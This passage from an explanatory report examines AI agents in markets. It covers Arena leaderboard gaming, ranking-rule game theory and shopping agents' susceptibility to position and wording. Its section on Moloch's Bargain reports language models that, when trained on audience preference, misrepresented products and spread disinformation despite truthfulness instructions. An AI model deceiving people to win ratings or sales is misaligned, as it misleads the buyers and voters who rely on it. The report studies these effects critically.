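A well-documented case of a large service that admitted agents without checking identities would help here. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is an obvious candidate. Staufer and colleagues name it among the developments that heightened concern about agents in 2026, but that does not show how the site checked its members or how many people controlled the accounts.

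### Ratings from people who cannot check the facts

Once agents are in the market, ratings and sales determine which ones remain, because developers copy successful agents and retire unsuccessful ones. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether this kind of selection favours deception. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

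For each item, a model wrote two versions. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, commented on the versions and chose one. The researchers then trained the model on the version that most of the audience chose. In a variant, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. The models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. GPT-4o checked the trained models' messages about new items against the source texts.

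The table gives the results for the variant with comments. The win rate is the share of contests the trained model won against the same model before training.

| Model and task | Win rate | Problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | Misrepresented product | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | Misrepresented product | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
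| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |

Deception rose in five of the six rows. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, which the product description did not mention. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

The paper's abstract makes the effect look larger and neater than it was. Its "14.0% rise in deceptive marketing" comes from the first row, where misleading pitches rose from about 23 to 26 per thousand. The abstract pairs this with a 6.3% increase in sales from the other training method, under which misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%, less than the variation between repeated runs of the judge.

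Two rows also don't fit the idea that models become less honest as they become more successful. Qwen's pitches became more misleading but hardly sold better, and Llama's posts won more often while containing less disinformation. When El and Zou described the simulated audience by age, income and similar facts instead of by biography, election disinformation no longer rose on average, but misrepresentation in sales still did, by 18%. So the evidence that selection can increase deception is reasonably good for sales and quite mixed elsewhere.

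Real people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches, in 520 of 925 comparisons. But neither they nor the simulated customers received a product. Someone who orders a silicone case and gets a leather one can return it and leave a bad review, and El and Zou accept that real users may penalise fabrications. Their experiment is therefore most relevant to platforms that rank sellers by clicks or first purchases. Ratings collected after delivery should be more reliable, but only for faults that buyers notice. In Anthropic's Project Deal, people barely noticed when a weaker agent got them worse prices.

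What a rating measures also matters. The simulated auctions and negotiations of 2026 showed that a score based only on wins or deals can miss both low earnings and deception. A platform that rated buyers' agents only on avoiding fraud would favour agents that rarely buy anything, like the shopping model in *Agent Bazaar*.

### How developers gamed a public ranking

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the votes into scores. A model with a 100-point lead over another should beat it about 64% of the time, and one with a 10-point lead about 51%.

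*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzes data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models. It found that a few companies had tested many versions of a model anonymously and could then publish only the best one. Meta had 27 such versions on the site before it released Llama 4. The method resembles a Sybil attack because one owner enters under many names and keeps the one that does best.

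Entering several versions of a model and keeping only the best score can raise that score even if all the versions are equally good. Singh's team entered the same model twice and got scores of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena objected that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is noise. That is correct, but a company that can discard the lower score still benefits from the noise.

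The size of the gain depends on how much the versions differ. If ten versions' scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, the best will on average be 46 points above their mean. With a standard deviation of 65, it will be 100 points above. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points from ten versions and about 50 points from 20, which imply very different spreads. Arena replied that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread arbitrarily. It estimates that the bias is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and shrinks to zero as new votes arrive.

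The two sides are partly measuring different things. Arena's estimate covers only the luck in a score, whereas the simulation also includes real differences between versions. Arena thinks it is good if testing helps a company find its best model. That is fair as long as voters reward the qualities users need, but the Llama 4 case suggests they may not always do so. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena wrote that the version Meta had entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena then added the publicly downloadable version.

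Companies also get data by taking part. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared less than 30%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to human voters. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes in the ranking, as they disclose.

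The two sides also disagree about access to private testing. Singh and colleagues saw no private tests by academic labs and concluded that only some developers knew of the option. Arena replied that it had published its policy in March 2024 and that the option was open to any developer.

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, still lets companies test several anonymous versions of a model and keeps the results private. But when a company releases a model tested this way, its score stays preliminary until enough people have voted on it after the release. This helps correct for a lucky score in testing, because the new votes played no part in choosing the version. A company that puts a model on the site before its general release must confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical. Arena has not adopted proposals to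 publish every private score or to cap the number of versions. Singh and colleagues suggested a cap of three at a time.

A seller in an agent market could do the same by launching 27 agents and keeping the one with the best early rating. The platform could respond by showing each owner's combined record, or by restarting the rating of any agent that its owner has picked from a batch, but both require reliable checks on who owns each agent when it enters the market.

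### When competition among imperfect agents serves users

There is also a mathematical argument that competition can protect users from biased agents. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) study a user who relies on AI advisers, none of which fully shares her interests. They prove that under certain conditions she does about as well as she would with a perfectly loyal adviser.

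In an example with invented payoffs, a traveller cannot judge three hotels herself, so she follows an agent's recommendation. Agent 1 has a stake in Hotel A and Agent 2 has a stake in Hotel B, but both otherwise want her to have a good stay.

| Payoff to | Hotel A | Hotel B | Hotel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Agent 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Agent 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

If she had only Agent 1, it would send her to Hotel A. Suppose instead that she can try both agents, learn how well each serves her, and keep the better one. If Agent 1 recommends A, Agent 2 gets only 0.1. If Agent 2 recommends C instead, she keeps Agent 2, which then gets 0.8. Agent 1 can't profitably get her back to A, because she prefers C. She ends up at the best hotel even though both agents are biased.

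It works because the biases cancel out: for every hotel, the average of the two agents' payoffs equals the traveller's own. The general condition allows unequal weights and some error. Let u be the user's payoff and U₁ to Uₖ the payoffs of the k agents. There must be weights w₁ to wₖ, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that

|w₁U₁ + … + wₖUₖ + c − u| ≤ ε

for every action she could take and every state of the world. If she picks one agent after a trial, then in any Nash equilibrium she gets at least what a perfectly loyal agent would give her, minus 2ε. The proof is short. In equilibrium, no agent gains by switching to the behaviour of a perfectly loyal one. Taking the weighted average of that statement over all the agents turns it into a statement about the user, because the average of their payoffs is nearly her own.

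The condition fails when the agents share a bias. Suppose both earn a commission from Hotel A, so that both have Agent 1's payoffs. Both then recommend A, neither gains by offering C, and the traveller gets 0.5. No choice of weights brings ε below 0.4, so the traveller is guaranteed only 0.8 − 2 × 0.4 = 0. This is a realistic worry if assistants generally take a fee from sellers, as Meta plans to do with Muse.

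The result also requires that the user can correctly estimate how well each agent serves her on average, that providers fix their agents' behaviour before she chooses, and that the market reaches an equilibrium. The requirements are stronger if she consults all the agents each time instead of picking one. In the simplest version of the result for that case, a single loyal agent must be able to teach her which action is best.

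Collina and colleagues also tested whether suitable weights tend to exist. They had an AI model rate 1,000 ethical scenarios under 100 differently worded prompts, and compared the results with its ratings under a reference prompt. The best weighted average had about 52% less error than the ratings from the best single prompt. For film ratings, with people's scores as the target, the reduction was about 71%. These results are encouraging, but they measure average squared error. The theorem requires the error to be small in every case that could matter. The researchers also solved small versions of the selection game with up to six agents. The user never did worse than the theorem predicts, and adding a second agent usually helped a good deal.

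El and Zou's results are consistent with the theorem because their set-up does not meet its conditions. Their audiences chose between messages without learning which were true. Collina and colleagues assume a user who knows what each agent is worth to her, and she would rate an agent lower if it invented a silicone case. The two versions that competed during training also came from the same model, so they did not provide a variety of aims.

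Real markets fall somewhere between the two. People can judge how well an agent books hotel rooms after a few trips, but they can hardly judge how well it handles a purchase they make once in ten years. Agents may also vary less than the number of products suggests, since Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in their index ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini. Products that share a model can still serve different commercial aims, but competition between them won't remove a fault that comes from the model.

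Sellers' agents are a harder case than advisers. If sellers want the sale whatever the room is like, no weighted average of their payoffs can match the traveller's, which depends on the room's quality. A platform can bring their interests closer to hers by making them refund guests when a room does not match its description, because they then lose money on the same rooms that disappoint her. The refund also leaves a record of the false description, which the platform can use in the seller's rating.

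## Choosing a ranking rule when AI writers compete for the top place

Sellers write their listings for the ranker as well as for customers. A hotel between a beach and a hiking trail can describe either one, and it will describe the beach if more people search for beaches. A ranking rule therefore sorts existing pages and also influences what people and their AI agents write next. In *Competitive Search*, Kurland and Tennenholtz (2022) give that name to search in which authors respond to rankings, and they stress that its effects go well beyond spam. Even if every page is honest and well written, many searchers may find nothing they want.

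### The publishers' game

Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting*, model this competition as a game in which each publisher's strategy is the topic it writes about. For every query, a ranking function gives each page a probability of taking first place. The model counts only first place because people pay most attention to the top result. User utility is what the reader gets from the top-ranked page. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the page is about the reader's topic and 0 if it isn't.

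Suppose 70 of 100 users want a guide to an island's beaches and 30 want one to its hiking trails. Two travel sites can each write one guide, and each earns money from every visit. The ranker shows the best match, splits users evenly between equally good guides, and shows nothing if no guide fits. Each cell gives the visits to site 1, then to site 2.

| | Site 2 covers beaches | Site 2 covers trails |
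|---|---|---|
| **Site 1 covers beaches** | 35, 35 | 70, 30 |
| **Site 1 covers trails** | 30, 70 | 15, 15 |

Both sites cover beaches and get 35 visits each. A site that switched to trails would get only 30, so neither switches, and the 30 hikers find no site about trails.

Now suppose that when only one site covers trails, the ranker also sends it six of the beach users. Covering trails then brings 36 visits, so one site switches. The other keeps 64 beach readers and has no reason to switch too. Six people get the wrong guide, but 94 get the right one, up from 70.

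This remedy can also do harm. If 90 users wanted beaches and 10 wanted trails, the ranker would have to divert 36 beach users to get one site to switch to trails, and only 64 people would get the right guide instead of 90. If the popular topic attracts p of the 100 users, the ranker must divert more than 1.5p − 100 of them, which leaves users better off overall only if p is below 80. If p is below about 67, the sites choose different topics without any diversion.

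The remedy also depends on how the sites earn money. A site that sells advertising earns something from the six misdirected users, but a hotel that earns only from bookings does not. Ben Basat and colleagues assume that publishers earn only from readers they satisfy. Under that assumption, they prove that with two publishers, two topics and one topic per page, no ranking function serves users better than ranking by relevance.

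### When relevance stops being the best rule

The probability ranking principle, which Stephen Robertson set out in 1977, is the theoretical basis of most search methods. A search engine that follows it orders pages by the probability that each is relevant to the query. For a fixed set of pages, this order maximizes the benefit to users, provided they all value results in the same way and the relevance of one page doesn't depend on another.

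Ben Basat and colleagues use the price of anarchy to measure how much users lose once publishers respond to the ranking rule. This is the highest total utility that publishers could produce, divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. In the island example, it is 100/70, or about 1.43, under relevance ranking. With the six diverted users, it falls to 100/94, or about 1.06.

For two equally skilled publishers who write single-topic pages, the price of anarchy under relevance ranking is at most 1.5, and no other rule guarantees a lower figure for every mix of queries. This changes if a page can cover two topics. Suppose two thirds of users want beaches, one third want trails, and a combined guide gives any reader 90% of the value of a dedicated one. Relevance ranking always ranks a dedicated guide above a combined one, so both sites write only about beaches, and users get 67% of the possible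 total value.

Ben Basat and colleagues propose a rule that sometimes puts the combined guide above a dedicated beach guide, here in about 29% of beach searches. A site then earns more by writing a combined guide than a second beach guide. By their formulas, users get 91% to 95% of the possible total, depending on which equilibrium the sites reach. Unlike the six diverted visits, this rule works even if sites earn only from satisfied readers, because the combined guide still gives beach users most of what they wanted. If a combined guide is worth at most a third as much as a dedicated one, randomising can't improve on the 1.5 guarantee.

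Relevance ranking can also fail when some publishers write better than others. Suppose beaches and trails are equally popular, and the two sites can write guides of the following quality (the numbers are invented):

| | Beach guide | Trail guide |
|---|---|---|
| **Site 1** | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| **Site 2** | 0.97 | close to 0 |

Under relevance ranking, site 1 writes the beach guide because it is slightly better at it. Site 2's beach guide never reaches the top, and hikers get almost nothing. Total utility is about 1.00, when it could have been 1.95.

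Ben Basat and colleagues' rule can solve this by tossing a coin for the top place whenever the weaker page is at least about 68% as good as the stronger one. If both sites wrote about beaches, site 1 could expect only 0.50, so it moves to trails, where it gets 0.98, and site 2 takes the beach readers. For two publishers, the rule guarantees a price of anarchy of at most 1.683, compared with 2 for relevance ranking. But when the stronger site does not move, half the readers get a guide that may be almost a third worse.

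### A fair and stable rule that sometimes shows nothing

In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers*, Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz (2018) prove that no ranking rule can be fair, stable and certain to show something every time. Publishers could reasonably demand both fairness and stability. A fair rule never shows a user an item worthless to her, gives equally good items equal chances of being shown, gives the best item a better chance than the rest, and decides for each user separately. Under a stable rule, there is always an equilibrium in which each publisher settles on one item.

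The proof resembles rock-paper-scissors. Two publishers choose from the same three items, and three users rank those items in rotated orders, so each item is worthless to one user and suits the other two to different degrees. Whichever item one publisher picks, the other can pick one that beats it, so the publishers keep switching. A ranker that always shows something can prevent this cycle only by ignoring which item a user prefers, which is unfair to the better item.

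Their solution, the Shapley mediator, gives up the third property. The Shapley value divides a joint gain by giving each member of a group the average amount they add, taken over every order in which the group could have formed. Here the joint gain is the best match that the publishers together offer a user, on a scale from 0 to 1, and each publisher's share becomes the probability that the ranker shows its item.

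The ranker draws a random number between 0 and 1, then picks at random among the items whose match is at least that high. Suppose one hotel matches a traveller's wishes at 0.8 and another at 0.5. If the number is below 0.5, the ranker picks between the two hotels with equal probability. If it is between 0.5 and 0.8, the ranker picks the first hotel, and if it is higher, the ranker picks nothing. The first hotel therefore appears 55% of the time and the second 25%, and the space stays empty the other 20%.

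For N items with matches σ₁ ≤ … ≤ σₙ in ascending order, and σ₀ = 0, the item in position j appears with probability

(σ₁ − σ₀)/N + (σ₂ − σ₁)/(N − 1) + … + (σⱼ − σⱼ₋₁)/(N − j + 1).

In Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz's example, a publisher can offer either an item that two of three users slightly prefer to its rival's, or an item that suits all three well. If the ranker always shows the best match, the first item gets two displays and the second gets one. The publisher therefore offers the first, and total user utility is 2.0, although the available items could have given 2.6. Under the Shapley mediator, the item that suits all three gets 1.6 expected displays and the other gets 0.7. The publisher switches, and user utility rises to 2.145, even though the mediator sometimes leaves the display space empty.

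The mediator also guarantees that publishers reach an equilibrium if they keep making changes that benefit them. Relevance ranking has a similar guarantee in the model of *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (2018), whether authors want views or clicks, but not in Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz's model, where each item can suit different users to different degrees.

Users have no such protection. In the worst case, both the mediator and a rule that always shows the best match can leave them with an arbitrarily small fraction of the possible utility. The losses are bounded if seeing nothing is as good for the user as seeing a perfect item, as when an app shows no advertisement. That bound doesn't apply to a traveller who needs a room tonight. The mediator also wouldn't help the island's hikers. It never shows a beach user a trail guide, so covering trails still brings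 30 visits, compared with 35 for the alternative.

### What students and AI authors wrote

Real publishers don't know the ranking function, so they have to infer it from past results. In *Information retrieval meets game theory*, Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017) ran the first controlled ranking contests, in which students edited pages over several rounds to raise their place for a given query. Students who lost tended to copy features of the winning page, a strategy called "mimicking the winner". Raifer and colleagues also showed in theory that this strategy leads to an equilibrium. Copying makes sense for each author because the winning page is the best available evidence of what the ranker rewards, but it also makes the pages more alike, an effect researchers call herding.

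In *CSP*, Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025) built a simulator in which AI authors compete for the top rank, and compared it with a contest between people. The AI contest had 30 games, each with four authors, one query and 30 rounds. All four authors ran on the same small model, Llama 3.1, and differed only in their assigned persona, such as a student or an editor. The human contest had 15 games, each with four students and seven rounds. Both contests used the same ranker, which compares the meaning of the query with that of the page.

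| | Students | AI authors |
|---|---|---|
| Different pages out of four, after seven rounds | 3.8 | 3.6 or 3.75, depending on the prompt |
| Quality of the top page, from 0 to 3 | 2.05 to 2.15 | 2.3 to 2.7 |
| Wins of the best author in a game, relative to an equal share | 2.62 | 1.4 |

Mordo and colleagues conclude that AI authors herd more than people do. The other similarity measures support this, but the gap in copied pages after seven rounds is tiny, and four copies of one model would probably write similar pages even without competition. The last row is more informative. If four authors were equally good, the luckiest would win about 1.8 times an equal share over seven rounds and about 1.4 times over 30. So some students were better at the game than others, while the AI authors' wins look random.

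The choice of model strongly affected how many pages stayed distinct. With five authors running on Google's Gemma 2, only about 2.5 of the five pages were still different at the end. Telling Llama authors not to copy kept more pages distinct, but human raters rated the top pages lower for quality and relevance in most rounds. A platform that bans copying may therefore lose some useful improvements along with the duplicates.

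The ranking function, by contrast, hardly affected the results. But the experiment did not test the theory, because all three rankers that Mordo and colleagues tried scored pages on relevance alone, without using randomness or rewarding variety. Authors were also tied to one query, so they could not move to a neglected topic as the travel site did. To test the theory, researchers would need to let AI authors choose between topics under different kinds of ranking rule.

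### Authors trained on the ranker's verdicts

AI writers that are prompted rather than trained get only a few past rankings to work from. In *RLRF* (reinforcement learning from ranker feedback), Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025) used rankings to train the writer itself. They trained a small model on pairs of pages that the ranker had placed first and last, so that it would write more like the first and less like the last. The training did not use the ranker's scores or code.

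The pairs were produced in two ways. In the simpler method, a model wrote several versions of one page and the ranker ordered them. In the other, five copies of a model competed for 30 rounds on each of 450 queries, so the pairs also reflected how rivals respond. The researchers then tested the trained author on 50 new queries, again over 30 rounds, against four untrained authors. An average author would win 20% of the rounds.

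| Training of the Mistral author | Rivals | Its wins | Best rival's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one page | Mixed models | 29% | 20% |
| Simulated contests | Mixed models | 60% | 11% |
| Simulated contests | Copies of its own untrained model | 75% | 10% |

Mistral was the weakest of the four models before training. But the advantage varied a good deal. A Llama author trained in simulated contests won 24% of rounds against mixed rivals, the same share as its best opponent.

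Some of the skill carried over to rankers that the author had not trained on. An author trained on one ranker won 27% to 29% of rounds under three other rankers, while an author trained on a different ranker won 44% to 58%. A platform therefore can't count on a new ranking function to make trained authors' skill useless.

The trained author won with pages that were more relevant than its rivals' in the first round and stayed closer to the original text through most of the contest. Its lead then shrank as the others caught up, which Mordo and colleagues attribute to herding. Training makes authors quicker to supply what a platform's ranker measures. This is good for users if the ranker measures what they need, but better authors will also neglect any need it leaves out, such as the hikers'.

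### Rewarding variety can make rankings unstable

Some of the same researchers had found that rewarding pages that differ from the ones above them can reduce herding, but can also keep publishers revising their pages indefinitely. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper with numerical simulations, examines two common ways to reward such differences. One rewards coverage of aspects of the query that higher pages have left out, and the other rewards novelty, meaning how much a page differs from those already in the list.

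The coverage method can make every page identical. Suppose two hotels compete for travellers, half of whom care about price and half about location. In the model, a page about one aspect gives full value to half the travellers and none to the rest, an average of 0.5. A page halfway between the two aspects gives everyone 0.75, so it ranks first. It leaves a quarter of each aspect uncovered, so a second halfway page adds 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 0.19, while a specialised page adds only 0.5 × 0.25 ≈ 0.13. Both hotels therefore write the halfway page, for a total value of about 0.94, even though one page on price and one on location would have given 1.00.

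Reinman and colleagues prove that this happens with any number of publishers if the aspects are spread symmetrically around an average. Otherwise, there may be no equilibrium. For example, with three publishers and one aspect three times as common as the other, at least one publisher can always gain by rewriting.

The novelty method prevents identical pages, because a copy of a higher-ranked page earns nothing. With two publishers, it leads to a stable outcome in which their pages differ. Reinman and colleagues give a case with three publishers that never settles, though part of their argument relies on numerical calculation. Constant rewriting costs publishers money, and a description that a traveller's agent has read may be gone a day later.

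Utility-induced ranking fills the list from the top, at each place choosing the page that adds the most value for users, given the pages above it. Under this rule, an equilibrium always exists. If "value" includes novelty, all the pages in the equilibrium are different. In simulations, two to ten publishers took turns improving their pages and reached an equilibrium every time.

The method breaks ties using a fixed order of publishers, and in the equilibrium that the proof constructs, they finish in that order. Reinman and colleagues suggest that the order could stand for outside factors such as a site's reputation. On a marketplace, the platform's list of favourites would decide who gets the best place. Random tie-breaking might be fairer, but Reinman and colleagues leave randomised rules for future work. They also assume that publishers know the ranking function and earn in proportion to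 the value users get.

### Which rule to choose, and what to watch

None of these rules is best for every market, so a platform has to decide which failure it can most easily detect and tolerate. Ranking by payment is a separate choice with its own problems.

| Rule | Where it fits best | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Sellers earn only from satisfied customers, and no topic dominates | Many near-identical pages for common requests and no good page for rarer ones |
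| Randomised exposure | Sellers gain from extra visits, or one page can serve several needs | Users keep landing on poorer matches, but nobody starts to serve the neglected group |
| Diversity through coverage | Some needs are clearly more common than others | All pages drift towards the same general description |
| Diversity through novelty | Few sellers compete for each request | Pages keep changing without becoming more useful |
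| Utility-induced ranking | The platform can estimate what each extra page adds | The same sellers stay on top when newcomers offer equally good pages |
| Shapley mediator | An empty space costs the user little, as with advertisements | People with an urgent need see nothing |

Ranking by relevance is a sensible starting point, because it is easy to explain and no user gets a worse page for someone else's benefit. Before moving away from it, the platform should count the requests that had no good match. Click records understate these, since a hiker who finds only beach guides may click on nothing. If the count is high, the platform can use the arithmetic of the island example to estimate roughly whether diverting some users would help more people than it hurts. It can try this on a small share of searches, but it has to run the trial long enough for authors to respond, because in the first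 week users will see only the worse results.

AI agents that search for people may also change how writers compete for rank. These agents can send many versions of the same request, and *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2025) cites earlier work in which more variations of a query made equilibrium unattainable. The paper also notes that rankers built on language models tend to rank AI-written text higher, which gives human authors another reason to have AI write for them. In Microsoft's simulated market, however, the order of search results hardly affected the leading models. If agents read the whole first page, first place is worth less than these models of ranking competition assume, and sellers will compete mainly to appear on the page.

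## Paid placement when the shopper is an AI agent

A platform can also sell places in its ranking, or rank by a mix of payment and relevance. If a traveller's agent reads every hotel on the page and picks the best one, a hotel that pays to come first wastes its money and the traveller loses nothing. But if the agent favours hotels listed higher, a hotel can in effect pay to be chosen, even when another would suit the traveller better. How much weight the platform can safely give to payments therefore depends on how agents react to position, labels and wording.

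### What sways an agent

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built ACES, a mock online shop that shows an agent eight products of one kind in two rows of four. The agent gets a screenshot and a request with no particular requirements, then buys one product. Between trials, the researchers shuffled the products and randomly changed their prices, ratings, review counts and badges, so any systematic difference in sales between positions or badges was caused by the position or badge itself. They analysed nearly 4,000 choices by each of three models.

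The table converts the results into money. It shows how much a seller could raise its price after each change without losing sales, or how much it would have to cut its price to keep them.

| Change to a listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from the bottom row to the top | +113% | +91% | +17% |
| "Overall Pick" badge from the platform | +92% | +65% | +138% |
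| Rating higher by 0.1 | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| "Sponsored" tag | −8% | −14% | −11% |

When a seller buys a labelled place, the better position makes an agent more likely to choose the product, but the tag partly offsets that gain. By these estimates, if an agent buys a product in the bottom row 10% of the time, a sponsored place in the top row would raise that to about 25% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 20% with GPT-4.1, but only to about 11% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best position also varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the middle of the top row, and moving a product to the top left corner brought only half the gain.

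Sellers can also change their wording. In a second experiment, GPT-4.1 rewrote one product's title to appeal to the shopping agent, with instructions not to invent features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points when the shopping agent was Claude, 5.6 when it was GPT-4.1 and 4.8 when it was Gemini. Three quarters of the tests showed no statistically significant change, but a few showed very large ones. A mousepad with a new title gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 and 2.0 with Gemini, the latter within the margin of error.

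In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how large a price increase a single added sentence could offset. They showed a model two matched products, added a sentence to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. For GPT-4o, "Recommended by audio experts" was worth 19.8% of the price of headphones, but only about 1.9% of the price of a coffee machine. "Only a few left in stock" was worth 1.6%.

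In ACES, telling agents to ignore position made no significant difference to position bias in Claude or GPT-4.1, and it weakened but did not remove Gemini's preference for the top row. The bias also persisted when agents received a plain text list instead of a screenshot.

### Why studies disagree about position

Work from 2026 confirms that agents react to these signals, but it doesn't show that position always has a large effect. In a later poster on ACES, which features Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues report effects in the same directions but don't give their sizes. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2026), Cherep, Ma and colleagues tested 17 models in over 80,000 shopping experiments and found that order, price, ratings and persuasive sentences all strongly influenced the models' choices.

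Position mattered much less in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), an audit in which models chose from lists of five hotels. On average across models, hotels listed second to fifth were 2 to 4 percentage points less likely to be chosen than the hotel listed first. Position had almost no effect on most models' choices, but Gemini 2.0 Flash favored the first hotel by about 26 points.

Magentic Marketplace, where Bansal and colleagues saw little effect of search order on the leading models, differs from ACES in at least three ways:

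- Their customers wanted particular dishes and amenities, which ruled out most restaurants. ACES shoppers had no stated requirements, so several products could seem equally good.
- Their agents could question businesses and wait for proposals, though they favoured whichever proposal came first. An ACES agent chose from what it saw on one page.
- ACES left out reasoning models and switched off optional reasoning, because shoppers want quick answers.

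Some evidence supports the first and third explanations. GPT-4o chose the first of two products in 56% of Buecheler and colleagues' trials, but about 65% when the added sentence gave it little reason to prefer either. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and found that position affected the final choice mainly when models used less reasoning effort. Nobody has changed these features one at a time within the same market, so the explanation remains a plausible guess.

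Studies also disagree about whether agents are easier to influence than people. Cherep and colleagues found agents far easier to sway. But Wadi and Ma found that agents were less deterred than people from inspecting low-ranked listings, and *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found that most models showed less position bias than humans when choosing songs.

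A platform therefore can't assume that first place is worth the same with every agent. By Buecheler and colleagues' method, it was worth at most 3.2% of the price to models that paid close attention to price, 14% to GPT-4o mini, and more than 80% to two small models that largely ignored price. Paid placement may harm users of cheap agents the most. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) discusses assistants that carry advertising, which pose a different problem because the agent's operator has an interest in what it chooses.

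### A market in which the platform and the sellers both learn

These experiments hold everything still except the listing. In a real market, the platform adjusts its ranking to earn more while sellers adjust their bids and descriptions. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated this with one platform, six sellers and an AI shopper that follows a fixed formula. The shopper gives product i the score

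Uᵢ = 0.15qᵢ − 0.30pᵢ + Bᵢ

where q is quality, p is price and B adds up the shopper's biases:

- 0.90 for a place in the top three, with another 0.40 for first place, and 0.15 for last place
- 1.20 for a platform badge, and −0.35 for a "Sponsored" label
- up to 1.50 for a description rewritten to sway the agent, with less effect in places the agent notices less
- 0.40 if the platform shows a decoy, meaning an inferior option that makes the product look good

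The shopper buys product i with probability exp(Uᵢ) / Σ exp(Uₖ), where Uᵢ is the product's score, so a higher score makes a purchase more likely but never certain. Consumer surplus, defined here as q − p, is 0.41 for the best seller's product and −0.12 for the worst seller's.

The platform ranks sellers by (1 − w)q + w(b/2), where q is quality, b is the seller's bid (0, 1 or 2) and w is the bid weight. The ranking depends only on quality at w = 0 and only on bids at w = 1. The platform chooses w from four values, decides who gets the badge and whether to show a decoy, and takes a cut of the winner's bid. Each seller chooses a bid and one of four levels of rewriting.

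Both sides use Q-learning. Each player keeps a running estimate of what each action earns, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries another at random. Neither starts with information about the shopper's biases. Affonso ran 100 trials of 20,000 rounds and measured the last 8,000 rounds of each.

| Who learns | Consumer surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (ranking by quality, no bids or rewriting) | 0.303 | |
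| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Both | 0.191 | −37.1% |

If the two effects were independent, surplus when both learn would be 0.303 − 0.081 + 0.030 = 0.252. It was 0.061 lower, a difference equal to about a fifth of the surplus in the fair market.

This is because rewriting amplifies whatever effect the ranking has. The next table applies the formula to four simple cases without bids or decoys, where the product that comes first gets the badge.

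| | Nobody rewrites | Everyone rewrites fully |
|---|---|---|
| **Sellers in order of quality** | 0.304 | 0.337 |
| **Sellers in reverse order** | −0.017 | −0.049 |

Rewriting helps a seller most when the seller is ranked first. In that position, it raises the best seller's share of sales from 61% to 71%, which benefits buyers, but it also raises the worst seller's share from 59% to 70%, which harms them. Whether rewriting helps or harms buyers therefore depends on which seller the platform ranks first.

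Affonso explains the gain in the sellers-only market differently, arguing that better sellers earn more per sale and can spend more on descriptions. But in the payoff formulas, sellers pay only for bids, so rewriting is free. Rewriting a description has more effect when the product is in first place, which is enough to explain the gain.

### How far to trust the simulation

The size of the harm depends heavily on the formula. Affonso set the position bonuses to match Claude Sonnet 4, which in ACES would pick the top-row product of two otherwise equal ones 77% of the time, compared with only about 59% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Price also affects choices far less in the formula than it did in the real models. In ACES, a move to the top row offset roughly a doubling of price for Claude, while in the formula a place in the top three offsets a price rise of 3.0, about six times the price of the most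 expensive product.

The shopper hardly responds to quality either. If it had no biases but kept the same weights on quality and price, it would choose almost at random, and buyers' surplus would be about 0.14, lower than the 0.191 they got when the platform and sellers were both exploiting the shopper. In the fair market, the biases help the buyer, because the badge and first place both go to the best product.

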